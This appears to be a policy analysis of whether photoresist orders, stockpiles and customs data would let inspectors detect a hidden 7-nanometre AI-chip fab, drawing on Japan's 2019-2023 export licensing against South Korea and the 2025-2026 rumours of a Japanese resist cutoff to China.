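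Flushing matters most for a new line. Connecting a resist to a track usually takes at least 8 to 10 litres of resist to flush out bubbles and other sources of defects. A line with three tracks, each with four immersion resists, would use roughly 100 to 120 litres this way before making any chips.

| For 10,000 wafer starts a month | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion coats per wafer (L) | 24 | 40 | 60 |
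| Volume per coat (v) | 0.5 mL | 1.5 mL | 3 mL |
| Rework and testing (r) | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Resist per wafer | 12 mL | 60 mL | 225 mL |
| Resist per month | 120 litres | 600 litres | 2,250 litres |
| One-gallon bottles per month | 32 | 160 | 590 |
| Resist per year | 1,440 litres | 7,200 litres | 27,000 litres |

The high case is almost 19 times the low one. Both cases are unlikely because each requires every input to be at the same end of its range, but the volume per coat alone accounts for a factor of six. An inspector who didn't know which nozzles a fab used could not estimate its output with any precision from its resist orders.

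The line would not need many scanners either. In the central case it makes 4.8 million immersion exposures a year. The American Enterprise Institute puts the theoretical limit of one ASML scanner at 2.4 million a year, so two scanners running nonstop could do the work, or four running at half that rate.

### From litres to AI chips

A die is the piece of silicon that becomes one chip. AI processors have very large dies, and a 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 dies of 8 square centimetres each. Many of them will not work, because a single defect can ruin a die. The simplest model of the share that survive is

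Y = e^(−A × D)

where Y is the yield, A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 0.14 for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, a measure that the industry normally gives per square centimetre. For a die of 8 square centimetres, that makes the yield about 33%. Some dies without defects also run too slowly or use too much power, and Patel and colleagues mention rumours that SMIC's large chips do poorly in this respect. A yield of 30% is therefore a reasonable assumption.

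At that yield, each wafer produces 18 working dies, so a hidden fab would need about 5,600 wafers to make 100,000. Those wafers would use about 330 litres of immersion resist in the central case, 67 litres in the low case and 1,250 litres in the high case. The central figure would fill fewer than 90 one-gallon bottles, which a small van could carry.

A fab with worse yields would be easier to detect, because it would use more resist per working chip. The American Enterprise Institute reports yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. If a hidden 7-nanometre line had the same yield, making 100,000 working dies would take about 8,300 wafers and 500 litres of resist.

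These figures cover only the processor die. An AI processor also needs stacked memory, and a state that made the memory in secret too would use more immersion resist.

A line that starts 10,000 wafers a month would be a very large violation. It would make about 2.2 million working dies a year, more than Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million, according to the American Enterprise Institute. A line a tenth that size would still make 216,000 dies a year and need only 60 litres of resist a month, or 16 bottles.

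### Declared fabs use far more of the same resist

China's known fabs use immersion resist for many legal products, including 28-nanometre chips and memory. Their total use is not public, but it can be roughly estimated from the number of scanners. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024. If these run at half their theoretical limit, they make 108 million exposures a year. At 1.5 millilitres of resist per exposure, they would use 162,000 litres a year.

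That is probably too low for the whole country, since Chinese fabs own several hundred of these machines, but it is still far more than a hidden line would need.

| Hidden line | Working dies per year | Resist per year | Share of 162,000 litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 wafers a month | 2,160,000 | 7,200 litres | 4.4% |
| 5,000 wafers a month | 1,080,000 | 3,600 litres | 2.2% |
| 1,000 wafers a month | 216,000 | 720 litres | 0.4% |

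Each share in the last column is also how much the declared fabs would have to overstate their own use to hide that line. If they overstated it by 4.4%, they could pass on enough resist for a line larger than Huawei's 2026 target requires. The uncertainty about volume per coat matters less here than in the earlier table, because if the hidden and declared fabs use similar nozzles, the volume cancels out and the share depends only on the number of coats.

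However, a state could free the 7,200 litres a hidden line needs each year by having its declared fabs overstate the volume of each coat by only 0.07 millilitres. If the fabs instead fitted narrow nozzles, cut the real volume from 1.5 millilitres to 0.5 and kept reporting the old figure, they would free 108,000 litres a year, enough for 15 such lines. Wei and Brainard calculate that a fab trying to save money, with 30,000 wafers a week and 30 lithography layers, would save 900 litres a week by using 1 millilitre less per coat.

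Checking each company separately makes missing resist easier to detect. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT is heading for about 350,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026, using immersion scanners and multiple patterning. Assuming ten immersion coats per wafer, CXMT would use about 63,000 litres of immersion resist a year. The largest hidden line would need 11% of that amount. However, a state could divert resist from several companies to keep each discrepancy small.

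Checking each formula separately would help even more, because a resist that a supplier has tuned for 7-nanometre chips has few other users. Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies would take about 89,000 wafers a year at the yield assumed above. If Huawei has 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity, as TMTPost reports, SMIC's total advanced capacity would be about 17,000 wafers a month. The real figure is probably larger, since Huawei also makes phone chips there. At 17,000 wafers a month, SMIC's 7-nanometre lines would use only about 1,000 litres of immersion resist a month, and a hidden line making 10,000 wafers a month would add nearly 60% to that. A line making 1,000 wafers a month would add about 6%, which SMIC could explain as rework.

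### Shelf life and stockpiling

Photoresist doesn't keep indefinitely. Wei and Brainard explain that its ingredients can separate in the bottle and form particles, which cause defects if they get through the filters. Its sensitivity to light can also drift, so a recipe that worked in January may print the wrong line width in December. Makers slow these changes by keeping the resist cold.

Photoresist has to stay between 4 and 10 °C through shipping and customs, and Shanghai Municipal Government (2024) published a question from a business worried that the refrigerant could run out during a long inspection. According to the reply, customs checks the documents for every import of hazardous chemicals and was preparing a list of trusted companies to speed up supplies for chipmakers. Each import therefore leaves a record in China, but the record is held by the government that might be hiding the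 fab.

#### How long resist lasts

Most commercial photoresists have a stated shelf life of at least six months. The German distributor MicroChemicals lists several Merck resists at six to nine months, but guarantees only three months of remaining shelf life on delivery, because Merck makes the resists in large batches at irregular intervals. These are older types of resist, and published shelf lives are harder to find for ArF immersion resists, which are chemically amplified, a type that tends to age badly.

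Resist can remain usable after its expiry date, which is a cautious limit. According to Kayaku Advanced Materials' *Shelf Life Policy*, Qnity extends the dates of some products. MicroChemicals' *General Information* recommends strict temperature control for using resist past its date. On a mailing list for university cleanrooms, Northfield (2023), in *Alternative distributor for SPR 955*, described a refrigerated jug of resist that still worked a couple of years after it expired. That was an older resist used in a laboratory, where small changes in the resist matter much less than they do at 7 nanometres. On the same list, Bordonaro (2024), an engineer at Cornell University, wrote in *Academic fab chemical starter recs* that most of the older resists age well, but that a chemically amplified one he named does so only if refrigerated.

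A hidden fab could therefore probably make photoresist with a six-month shelf life last a year if it refrigerated the resist well and tested it regularly. Keeping resist for several years would risk ruining wafers that take months to make.

#### How much a stockpile could produce

Space would not limit a stockpile, because a year's supply for the largest line is 7,200 litres, and the bottles would fit in a refrigerated shipping container. Six months' supply is 3,600 litres, enough to process 60,000 wafers, which would yield about 1.1 million working dies.

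A smaller project might never need to reorder. Suppose a state bought 330 litres of resist just before an agreement took effect, to make 100,000 dies. If each wafer spent three months in the fab, the line could start about 1,900 wafers a month for three months and finish the last of them before the resist was six months old. Inspectors who began monitoring orders on the day the agreement took effect would see no resist orders from this project.

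A line that ran for years would have to keep buying resist, probably at least once or twice a year. If its supply stopped, it could not easily switch to another product. TrendForce, citing the South Korean outlet The Elec, reported in 2026 that even changing the raw materials of an existing resist requires a new qualification.

A state with large declared fabs could get around the expiry dates by having those fabs keep a reserve of several months, using the oldest bottles first and replacing them with new ones so that none expired. At the rate estimated above, a three-month reserve would hold about 40,000 litres, more than five years' supply for the largest hidden line. The fabs could send some of this reserve to the hidden line without placing extra orders at first. Inspectors would notice only if they counted the bottles in storage as well as the deliveries.

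### How likely an inspector would be to notice

A hidden 7-nanometre line would be hard to run without immersion resist. A Chinese review, *Progress and Challenges of Lithographic Materials for Multi-patterning Process*, calls immersion lithography with multiple patterning essential for China's chip industry because the country can't import EUV machines. Dry ArF lithography, a clumsier alternative, would also need regular deliveries of resist. But the amounts are small, so whether they reveal the line depends on how the resist reaches the fab.

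If it comes through a declared fab, the inspector has to find a small surplus in a large total. Suppose that the inspector can estimate the fabs' true needs with a typical error of σ, and finds a surplus d that exactly matches the needs of a suspected line. If the errors follow a bell curve, the surplus multiplies the odds that the line exists by

e^(d² ÷ 2σ²)

For the largest line in the table, d is 4.4%. The odds rise by a factor of only about 1.5 with a typical error of 5%, but more than tenfold with an error of 2%. For the line of 1,000 wafers, even an error of 2% leaves the odds almost unchanged. The formula also assumes honest mistakes, and a state could hide the surplus by falsifying its rework or nozzle figures.

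A separate fab that ordered under its own name would be much easier to find, because it would have no legal production to explain even 16 bottles a month. A government would probably expect this and route the orders through a declared fab.

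## Japan's photoresist licensing against South Korea, 2019 to 2023

From July 2019 to March 2023, Japan required exporters of certain photoresists to name the end user and obtain approval before filling a South Korean order. Japan's officials were doing roughly what an inspector under an AI chip agreement would want to do, although no such agreement was involved. The main difference is that South Korea's fabs were well known and had no reason to hide their purchases. The episode can therefore show how much a supplier's government can learn about orders, but not how well it would detect a buyer who lies.

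### The July 2019 decision

Japanese companies had been shipping these photoresists to South Korea under bulk licences, which cover many deliveries and last up to three years. South Korea was on Japan's white list of trusted destinations, so even exporters without a formal compliance programme could get these licences.

On 1 July 2019 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gave three days' notice that it would end this arrangement for three materials: photoresist; hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used in displays. METI's announcement, *大韓民国向け輸出管理の運用の見直しについて* (2019), said that trust between the two countries had been badly damaged and that unspecified "inappropriate cases" had occurred. METI also began the process of removing South Korea from the white list. Press reports linked the decision to a dispute over compensation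 for wartime labour (Makioka and Zhang, *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, 2023).

Exporters now had to apply for individual licences, giving the end user, the product's specifications and other details of each contract. METI's *「輸出貿易管理令の運用について」等の一部を改正する通達について* (2019) required them to send these applications to the ministry's head office instead of its regional offices, so one office received them all.

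Accounts differ on what a single licence covered. *Japan announces stringent licensing procedures for exports to Korea* (2019), written by the accounting firm EY for its clients, says that they needed one for each export. CISTEC's *Opinion on the Republic of Korea's Draft of Revised Notice* (2019) says that one licence covered a whole contract and was normally valid for six months. CISTEC, a Japanese non-profit that helps companies comply with export controls, wanted to show that the measure was mild, but it also knows the procedure well. If CISTEC is right, METI could see who was buying and what they had ordered, but would have needed customs or supplier records to follow each delivery.

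### Which photoresists needed a licence

The rule defined photoresists mainly by the wavelength for which the maker had optimised them. According to EY's summary of the legal text, the rule treated each class as follows.

| Photoresist | Wavelength | Individual licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | 436 and 365 nm | No |
| KrF | 248 nm | No |
| ArF, dry and immersion | 193 nm | No |
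| Positive resists for wavelengths between ArF and EUV | 15 nm to just under 193 nm | Yes |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | Yes |
| Resists for electron or ion beams | Not defined by wavelength | Yes, if sensitive enough |
| Resists for imprint lithography, which stamps the pattern | Not defined by wavelength | Yes, for lines of 45 nm or less |

In a positive resist, the developer removes the areas that light has reached. The rule also covered resists designed for surface imaging, in which only the top of the film records the pattern.

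The rule did not cover ArF resist, which is used with 193 nm light, because it applied to wavelengths "less than 193 nm". Several South Korean experts missed this at first. For example, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University told the technology newspaper ETNews that Japan had targeted both the ArF and the EUV resists that Samsung and SK Hynix used. ETNews later reported that ArF resist was not regulated, and CISTEC says that exports of the resists used in mass production continued without interruption.

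METI would therefore have learned nothing from this licensing about ArF immersion resist going to a hidden 7-nanometre fab. The definition of the resists covered came from a control list that Japan had agreed with other countries, and CISTEC stresses that Japan did not draw it up for South Korea. An AI agreement that relied on existing export licences would also miss these shipments.

### Approvals, easing and the end of the measure

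Chipmakers had reason to worry about delays. An industry representative told ETNews that photoresist stocks would last only about a month, and that companies could not stockpile much because the material expires. South Korea's prime minister announced the first approval, for a batch of EUV resist, on 8 August, 35 days after the rule took effect (Nam, 2019, *Japan approves chip material export to Seoul*).

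Japanese law allowed METI up to 90 days to decide on an export licence application, but CISTEC says that applications without problems usually took about 30. CISTEC's *日韓間の混乱を招いた安全保障輸出管理に関する誤解* (2019) cites South Korean reports that several EUV resist licences had taken 30 to 40 days. The first licence for hydrogen fluoride, which can also be used to make chemical weapons, took 57 days.

Hiroshige Seko, Japan's trade minister, said that Japan did not usually announce individual approvals but had announced the first one because South Korea was calling the measure an export ban (quoted in Notebookcheck's *Trade war journal*). Other governments would not normally see records of such approvals unless an agreement gave them access.

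Japan first relaxed the rule on 20 December 2019, when METI's *包括許可取扱要領の一部を改正する通達* (2019) made photoresist, but not the other two materials, eligible for a type of bulk licence tied to a particular customer. METI gave one exporter a licence of up to three years to supply one South Korean partner, citing the two companies' good record with each other, according to Dawn's *Japan eases export controls against South Korea* (2019). Such a licence is a sensible way to save work, but a state planning to cheat could order honestly for six months and then exploit the lighter checks.

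South Korea had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) (dispute DS590). The complaint, filed on 11 September 2019, challenged the individual licences but not the removal from the white list, according to CISTEC's *日本の対韓輸出管理の運用見直しと安全保障輸出管理のWTO適合性について* (2019). The two governments held formal consultations that October and November, according to METI's list of events. In June 2020 South Korea revived the complaint and asked for an expert panel to judge it, saying that Japan had shown no willingness to settle (The Japan Times, 2020).

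The WTO set up the panel on 29 July. South Korea argued that the licences caused unnecessary delays and added to costs and uncertainty, according to Asia Economy's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO*. CISTEC answered that WTO rules make an exception for national security. The panel never ruled on the dispute, because South Korea withdrew the case in 2023 as part of a wider improvement in relations.

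The measure ended after three days of talks in March 2023. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) credits South Korea with strengthening its export controls and notes its promise to withdraw the WTO complaint. METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice on the Operation* (2023) again allowed exporters to use bulk licences for all three materials from 23 March, but only the type that requires a strict compliance programme. The exporter again had the main responsibility for checking the end user.

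### What Japan learned about end users

Seko partly explained the original problem in July 2019, when he said that South Korean customers for these materials habitually placed repeated orders at short notice. CISTEC suspects that exporters in a hurry had not properly checked where the goods would end up.

CISTEC found a possible example in press reports about hydrogen fluoride. The headquarters of South Korean chipmakers apparently bought it for the whole group and sent some to their plants in China. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that South Korea exported 4,050 tonnes to China in 2018, much of it originally Japanese. That equals 11% of the 36,800 tonnes Japan sent to South Korea that year. Yet Japan granted the simple bulk licences for white-list countries on the assumption that the final user was in South Korea, and exporters did not need a signed pledge about how the customer would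 use the material.

This may not have been METI's concern. CISTEC had no inside knowledge of the decision, and Seko said that the inappropriate cases did not involve specific exports from South Korea to third countries. CISTEC interprets his statement as a denial of rumours of smuggling to North Korea.

Even so, the hydrogen fluoride trade resembles the way a declared fab might pass photoresist to a hidden one, except that other governments had records of the trade. A South Korean official told Nikkei that exporters to China had to name the end user and promise to respect it, and Chinese customs recorded about 4,000 tonnes arriving, nearly all in the two provinces where the chipmakers had plants. Japan could have combined these records to work out roughly where the material went, without any new licences. By contrast, photoresist that moved from a declared Chinese fab to a hidden one would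 not cross a border, so there would be no second customs record to compare.

Individual licences gave METI information that only exporters had previously held. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), the trade minister said that officials had confirmed the use and destination for every licence. They then used the accumulated results when they reviewed South Korea's controls. He gave no example of misuse.

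CISTEC says that licensing made the goods traceable, so that Japan's exporters and government could now follow them to their final user. This slightly overstates the gain, because a licence application records only where the buyer says it will use the resist. There is also no way to estimate how often METI would have detected diversion, because there is no known case of diverted photoresist.

### The Belgian route

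By mid-August 2019, about six weeks after Japan tightened its export licensing, Samsung was buying photoresist from a Belgian company, according to a Nikkei report summarised in *Imec jv said to be supplying photoresist to Samsung* (2019). The seller was believed to be the EUV Resist Manufacturing & Qualification Center, a joint venture between JSR and the research centre imec.

The speed is less surprising given that the joint venture was already three years old, so Samsung did not have to wait for anyone to build a factory or invent a formula. Japan's rules may not have applied to the plant because photoresist made in Belgium is not a Japanese export. This is a simpler explanation than the plant's age, which the summary suggests was the reason.

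Samsung reportedly bought up to ten months' worth of one type of resist, according to an article by the logistics company DHL. Ten months is longer than the stated shelf life of some resists, so Samsung may have spread out the deliveries or expected to use some of the resist past its expiry date.

Resist made in Japan might also have reached South Korea indirectly. Exporters could still use bulk licences to sell stock to distributors in white-list countries before anyone knew who the final user was. CISTEC (2020) noted that some of this stock could then be re-exported to South Korea, and that the wording of the rules did not seem to require exporters to check.

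An inspector who read only METI's licence files might have concluded that Samsung was using less EUV resist. JSR's sales reports would have corrected that mistake only if they covered its joint ventures as well as its wholly owned subsidiaries. The press found the new supplier quickly, but Samsung wasn't trying to keep its need for photoresist secret.

### How much the trade statistics revealed

Before the dispute, South Korea bought nearly all its photoresist from Japan. Makioka and Zhang give its imports by country for 2018.

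| Country | Imports in 2018 | Share of total | Average price per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $398 million | 88.0% | $150 |
| United States | $29.7 million | 6.6% | $116 |
| China | $12.2 million | 2.7% | $5 |
| Belgium | $3.9 million | 0.9% | $6 |
| Singapore | $2.2 million | 0.5% | $2 |
| Taiwan | $0.9 million | 0.2% | $14 |

South Korea's trade association put Japan's share higher, at 91.9% for January to May 2019, possibly because it used a narrower customs category.

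Makioka and Zhang also chart monthly imports up to May 2021. Purchases from Japan jumped in July 2019, probably because buyers were stocking up, then dipped slightly for several months before recovering. Other South Korean figures fit this pattern. CISTEC quotes a trade ministry figure of about $80 million for July imports of all three materials from Japan. The average for January to May was about $29 million a month, based on the total in The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan's wartime history*, although the two figures may not cover the same products.

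Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of other products and to other countries, to separate the effect of the licences from other changes. Exports of hydrogen fluoride fell by 87.9%, but those of photoresist and fluorinated polyimide did not fall. The licences could still have stopped shipments of EUV resist completely without visibly changing the photoresist total, because EUV resist has no customs code of its own and CISTEC puts the controlled resists at less than 1% of the volume.

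The same problem would prevent an inspector from finding a hidden fab in these figures. At $150 a kilogram, Japan's 2018 sales to South Korea come to about 2,650 tonnes. A hidden line that starts 10,000 wafers a month would need only about 7 tonnes of immersion resist a year. That is less than 0.3% of the trade, far smaller than normal month-to-month variation.

Belgium stood out more because it had sold so little before. In 2018 its exports to South Korea in this category averaged only $6 a kilogram, so most of them were probably not advanced photoresist. The value of these imports and their price per kilogram began to rise just after Japan introduced the licences. The higher price is consistent with Samsung having started to buy expensive EUV resist there. An inspector could look for similar price jumps elsewhere, and should also use the exporting country's statistics, because a government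 with a secret fab might falsify its own.

In a revised version of the study, Makioka and Zhang (2024) again found that South Korea had shifted some purchases to Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. This result covers all three materials, so it doesn't show that the United States or Taiwan became an important source of photoresist.

### South Korean substitutes

Replacing the Japanese suppliers was much harder than buying from one of their foreign plants. Dongjin Semichem could already supply Samsung with KrF resist in 2019, but KrF resist did not need an individual licence. One industry expert told ETNews that it would take at least five years to replace the controlled resists completely. Dongjin has since worked on its own EUV resist.

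Japanese firms also considered making more of their products in South Korea. According to ETNews, JSR looked into building an ArF resist line at Ochang, where it already had a display materials plant, and told Samsung about the idea. Japan had not restricted ArF resist, so the line would have protected Samsung against future controls but not helped with its immediate problem. Makioka and Zhang found that South Korean companies and local subsidiaries of Japanese companies increased production in South Korea after July 2019, though they do not attribute the increase to photoresist in particular.

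Switching plants and switching suppliers would affect monitoring differently, because sales from a JSR line in South Korea would still be in JSR's books but a South Korean company's sales would not. Within a few weeks or months, a state trying to avoid scrutiny could probably switch only to another plant of the same supplier.

Even investing abroad did not guarantee South Korean chipmakers independence from Japan. Samsung and SK Hynix had invested in Inpria, an American developer of EUV resist, but Jang's *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share* reports that the Japanese company JSR bought it in 2021. The purchase reduced the chipmakers' choice of suppliers, but it would also have left an inspector with one fewer company to ask.

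## The 2025 and 2026 reports that Japan had stopped photoresist sales to China

In November 2025 and again in June 2026, reports spread on Chinese social media that Japanese companies had stopped selling photoresist to China. Neither the companies nor the Japanese government confirmed the reports. Japan had published a rule when it began requiring licenses for exports to South Korea, but there was no such rule this time, so commentators turned to customs statistics. An inspector looking for a hidden fab might have to rely on the same statistics, so the episode is a fair test of what can be learned from them.

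### The first reports, November and December 2025

The first claims appeared around 18 and 19 November 2025, during a diplomatic dispute. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan, and China had stopped importing Japanese seafood. According to Asia Times, people on Chinese social media alleged that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had suspended photoresist shipments. None of the three makes photoresist. Canon and Nikon build lithography machines, and Mitsubishi Chemical sells a raw material to resist makers.

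Asia Times suspected Chinese stock speculators of spreading the rumours. Between 19 and 24 November, shares in the resist maker Nata Opto-electronic rose by 11.1%, and those in the parent company of its rival Beijing Kehua by 14.1%. Shares in Guofeng New Materials, which investors also associated with photoresist, rose by 46.5%. Shareholders in these companies benefited from the rumours, but the gains do not establish that speculators started them.

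The story became more definite as it was repeated. On 1 December, the South Korean newspaper article *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* (Asia Business Daily, 2025) cited Asia Times for the claim that Japan appeared to have suspended all shipments. It added that people in the industry considered the matter settled, and it treated the naming of Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical as a sign that the measure was real. Yet Asia Times had described the claims as unverified and any restriction as difficult to confirm.

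Two days later TrendForce summarised a more plausible Commercial Times report that Shin-Etsu and TOK had paused ArF shipments to certain Chinese fabs. Industry sources told the newspaper that Shin-Etsu may instead have been short of capacity for KrF resist and limited its supplies to smaller Chinese fabs, which set off the speculation.

Shin-Etsu had reportedly halted deliveries to China in 2021 because of production limits. A pseudonymous columnist quoted by Asia Times claims that this cut SMIC's efficiency by 20%. That figure is poorly sourced, but a supplier can clearly stop deliveries for reasons unrelated to diplomacy.

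Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, reportedly denied on 3 December that Japan had stopped the exports. This is a secondhand account from Shi Yanhong (2026), a Chinese commentator who examined both waves of rumours in *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* ("Japan doesn't dare cut off photoresist").

### The second reports, June and July 2026

A more detailed version spread at the end of June 2026 and named four companies that do make photoresist: TOK, JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm. In Shi's account, the companies had supposedly refused all new Chinese orders for ArF and EUV resist, sharply reduced new KrF orders and withdrawn their engineers from Chinese fabs. Deliveries under existing contracts would supposedly now take six to eight months.

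Some posts added import figures. One claimed that China had bought 111.3 tonnes of semiconductor-grade resist from Japan in the first quarter, 95% less than a year earlier, and none in February. Another claimed that China had imported no ArF or EUV resist for five months and that its fabs had enough left for one or two months. A lack of EUV resist imports would have been normal, since Chinese fabs have no EUV production lines.

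*中國晶片陷危機* (2026), published on 2 July in The Epoch Times, a Taiwanese newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, repeated the story as a market rumour. *大陸不是南韓* (2026), a column on the Taiwanese site Yam News, traced it entirely to self-published media. Chinese state media had not confirmed it, and the four companies had disclosed nothing. Shi also found no report of it in the Japanese or Chinese trade press.

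Meanwhile, on 29 June China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) publicly banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 20 Japanese organisations and tightened checks on 20 more. In its statement, *商务部新闻发言人就对日相关出口管制措施答记者问*, the ministry complained of Japanese rearmament but did not mention photoresist, although an embargo on a vital chip material would have been an obvious grievance to include.

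In September China also began to demand deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to form thin films on chips. Shin-Etsu was among the exporters affected, and Kihara protested publicly, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). Beijing would probably have protested just as publicly against a formal Japanese ban on photoresist.

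SMIC's results are better evidence than these silences. If ArF deliveries had stopped in January and fabs held only a month or two of stock, production should have suffered by spring. But James reported that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter. Much of that capacity is for older chips that need little or no ArF resist, so some advanced lines could still have been short. Still, a complete five-month stop is hard to reconcile with a record quarter.

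The Japanese companies also had commercial reasons to keep selling. Shi estimates that China accounts for about a third of world demand, and argues that the suppliers could not recover their research costs without Chinese sales. Sugimoto's August article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, *フォトレジストに露光装置* (2026), described China's drive to make its own chip materials as a growing threat to Japanese firms, and an embargo would speed up that drive.

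An unannounced restriction is harder to rule out. Suppliers could have quietly delayed deliveries, sent fewer engineers or turned away particular customers. Supply did become tighter later in the year, but for everyone. TMTPost's *海外光刻胶涨价潮起，国产验证周期从1-2年缩至6-12月* reported in September that Japanese resist makers were raising prices. The Chinese finance site 东方财富网 (2026) reported on 1 December, in *日本JSR光刻胶交货周期据悉从约三个月延长至四个月*, that JSR's delivery time had grown from about three months to four. Neither report attributes these changes to a restriction on sales to China.

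A day later, 中财网's *三井并购JSR加速光刻胶供应链重构 国产替代逻辑升维* (2026) described Japanese supplies of high-end resist to China as tightening, without giving evidence. The article was mainly about Mitsui Chemicals' plan to buy JSR for ¥1.84 trillion. The purchase would end the state-backed fund's control of JSR.

### Whether photoresist exports to China need a licence

Press accounts contradict each other on how Japanese law treats photoresist exports, and the Yam News column contains both versions: that photoresist is on no Japanese embargo list, and that Japan amended its export rules in November 2025 to add ArF and EUV resist to the control list, and lengthened reviews from 30 days to 90.

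METI's summary of the November 2025 amendment contradicts the second version. It lists three goods that Japan would newly control for all destinations from 14 February 2026: peptide synthesisers, powders of certain metals and alloys, and certain reprogrammable modules. Photoresist is not among them. The amendment also revised the specifications of some goods already on the list, but the column describes a new addition.

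The control list behind the 2019 licences for South Korea already covered EUV resist, so it did not need to be added. Because that list was not specific to South Korea, a Japanese company almost certainly also needs a licence to sell EUV resist to China, and METI can grant or refuse that licence.

ArF resist falls just outside the same list, so the claim that no resist is listed is correct for ArF but not for EUV. The claim that resist was added in November 2025 is wrong for both.

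Even an unlisted product can need a licence under Japan's catch-all rules, which apply to goods that might help someone make weapons. CISTEC reports that Japan added a list of foreign users of concern for conventional weapons to these rules in 2025. A supplier might therefore need permission to sell ArF resist to a particular Chinese buyer. The column's claim that about 110 Chinese chip companies must now document how they use their purchases could be a garbled account of this list.

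The rumour that reviews had lengthened to 90 days may have come from presenting the usual 30 days for an export licence as the old review time and the long-standing legal limit of 90 days as the new one. According to the column, TOK and other companies also extended the approval period for i-line and KrF resist to 90 days on 30 December 2025. Companies don't approve export licences, so this might refer to delivery times.

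The November amendment may also have added to the confusion by extending an existing scheme to more technologies. According to METI, companies in this scheme report planned transfers of important technology in advance and discuss the risks with officials. The scheme covers know-how, so it could affect a supplier planning to share a manufacturing process, but it would not delay a delivery of resist.

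### The earlier case for an embargo

Calls to cut off China's photoresist supply predated the rumours. In early 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict sales of some lithography machines to China, and SemiAnalysis criticised them for leaving out photoresist. It argued that Japan could stop any country from making chips by withholding resist, whereas blocking new machines would do little about those China already had. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could make well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres by reassigning scanners it owned, and concluded that resist shipments had to stop as well.

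The argument is right about China's dependence, but an embargo would affect far more than AI chips. By SemiAnalysis's own calculations, even KrF scanners can reach the line spacing of a 14-nanometre process with multiple patterning. Blocking that node would therefore require an embargo on KrF resist too, which is used to make a huge range of ordinary products.

An embargo would also hinder monitoring. Suppliers that sold nothing to China would have no Chinese orders for an inspector to examine, and Chinese fabs would have to switch to domestic resist, whose sales records are in China. An inspector looking for a hidden fab would learn more if the trade continued and the sellers kept good records.

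Japan did not follow the advice. It placed 23 types of chipmaking equipment under export control in July 2023 and extended its semiconductor controls in 2025, but Shi notes that it never banned photoresist exports.

### Two versions of the customs figures

According to the Yam News column, a search of the Chinese customs database for photoresist (code 3707909010) showed imports of 21,100 tonnes from Japan in January to May 2026, slightly more than in the same months of 2025. Shi also cites Chinese customs but gives much lower figures.

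| Month in 2026 | Photoresist imports from Japan | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1,622 tonnes | 52 tonnes |
| February | 1,495 tonnes | 53 tonnes |
| March | 1,958 tonnes | 63 tonnes |
| April | 1,910 tonnes | 64 tonnes |
| May | 1,939 tonnes | 63 tonnes |
| Total | 8,924 tonnes | 59 tonnes |

Shi's figures are more credible because they give each month separately. At the same pace, imports would reach about 21,400 tonnes in a full year. The column's five-month figure of 21,100 tonnes is so close to this that it may actually be a twelve-month total. Shi doesn't name a customs code, though, so the two sources could also be counting different products.

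Imports did not collapse in either version. February imports look low only because the month is short, and daily imports rose by nearly a fifth in March and stayed at that level.

However, these figures cannot disprove the second wave's central claim, that suppliers had stopped taking new orders, because customs officers record resist when it arrives. With delivery times of three months or more, a company that refused all orders in June would still have been shipping in August, and figures that end in May could neither confirm nor rule out such a refusal. The column claims that new ArF orders had fallen almost to zero by May while older orders were still arriving, but it gives no source.

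### What the customs code covers

The Chinese tariff code's only description is "photoresist", according to Treayo's guide *What is the China import tariff for HS 3707909010 (光刻胶)?*. Customs records the imports in kilograms and does not separate them by wavelength, purity or use, so the total combines resist for display panels, old power chips and 7-nanometre processors.

The first six digits of the code, 3707.90, are used internationally and cover photoresists far older than those for ArF immersion. In *Reconsideration of Headquarters Ruling Letter (HRL) 085914* (1991), U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified three photoresists under 3707.90, including one of these older types, a rubber-based resist dissolved in xylene.

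Countries can add their own digits to the code to make finer distinctions, but they usually do so for tax reasons. China's customs administration, 海关总署 (2023), says in a notice that it creates ten-digit codes when a tax policy applies to only part of a tariff line. China charges no import duty on any photoresist under the code, so its tax officials have little reason to distinguish ArF from the rest.

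Japan's records may be no more detailed. Treayo counts only two Japanese import codes under heading 3707, which covers photographic chemicals in general, compared with ten each in South Korea and the United States. If Japan's export codes are as broad, an inspector could compare Japanese and Chinese figures to find missing tonnes but couldn't tell which grade was missing.

Prices confirm that most of the trade is not advanced resist. South Korea paid an average of $150 a kilogram for Japanese photoresist in 2018. At that price, 21,400 tonnes would cost $3.2 billion, about as much as the world spent on semiconductor photoresist in 2025. That is more than four times Shi's estimate of the Chinese market in 2024, $771 million. Most of the tonnage must therefore be much cheaper material.

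### How much a cutoff or a hidden fab would change the total

The earlier calculation of what China's declared fabs use gives an estimate of the size of the ArF immersion trade. The scanners that Chinese companies bought in 2024 would need about 162,000 litres of immersion resist a year, or about 162 tonnes at roughly a kilogram per litre. China owns several times as many scanners as its companies bought that year, so the table also includes a figure four times as high. Both rows assume that all the resist comes from Japan.

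| Event | Change in monthly imports | Share of an average month |
|---|---|---|
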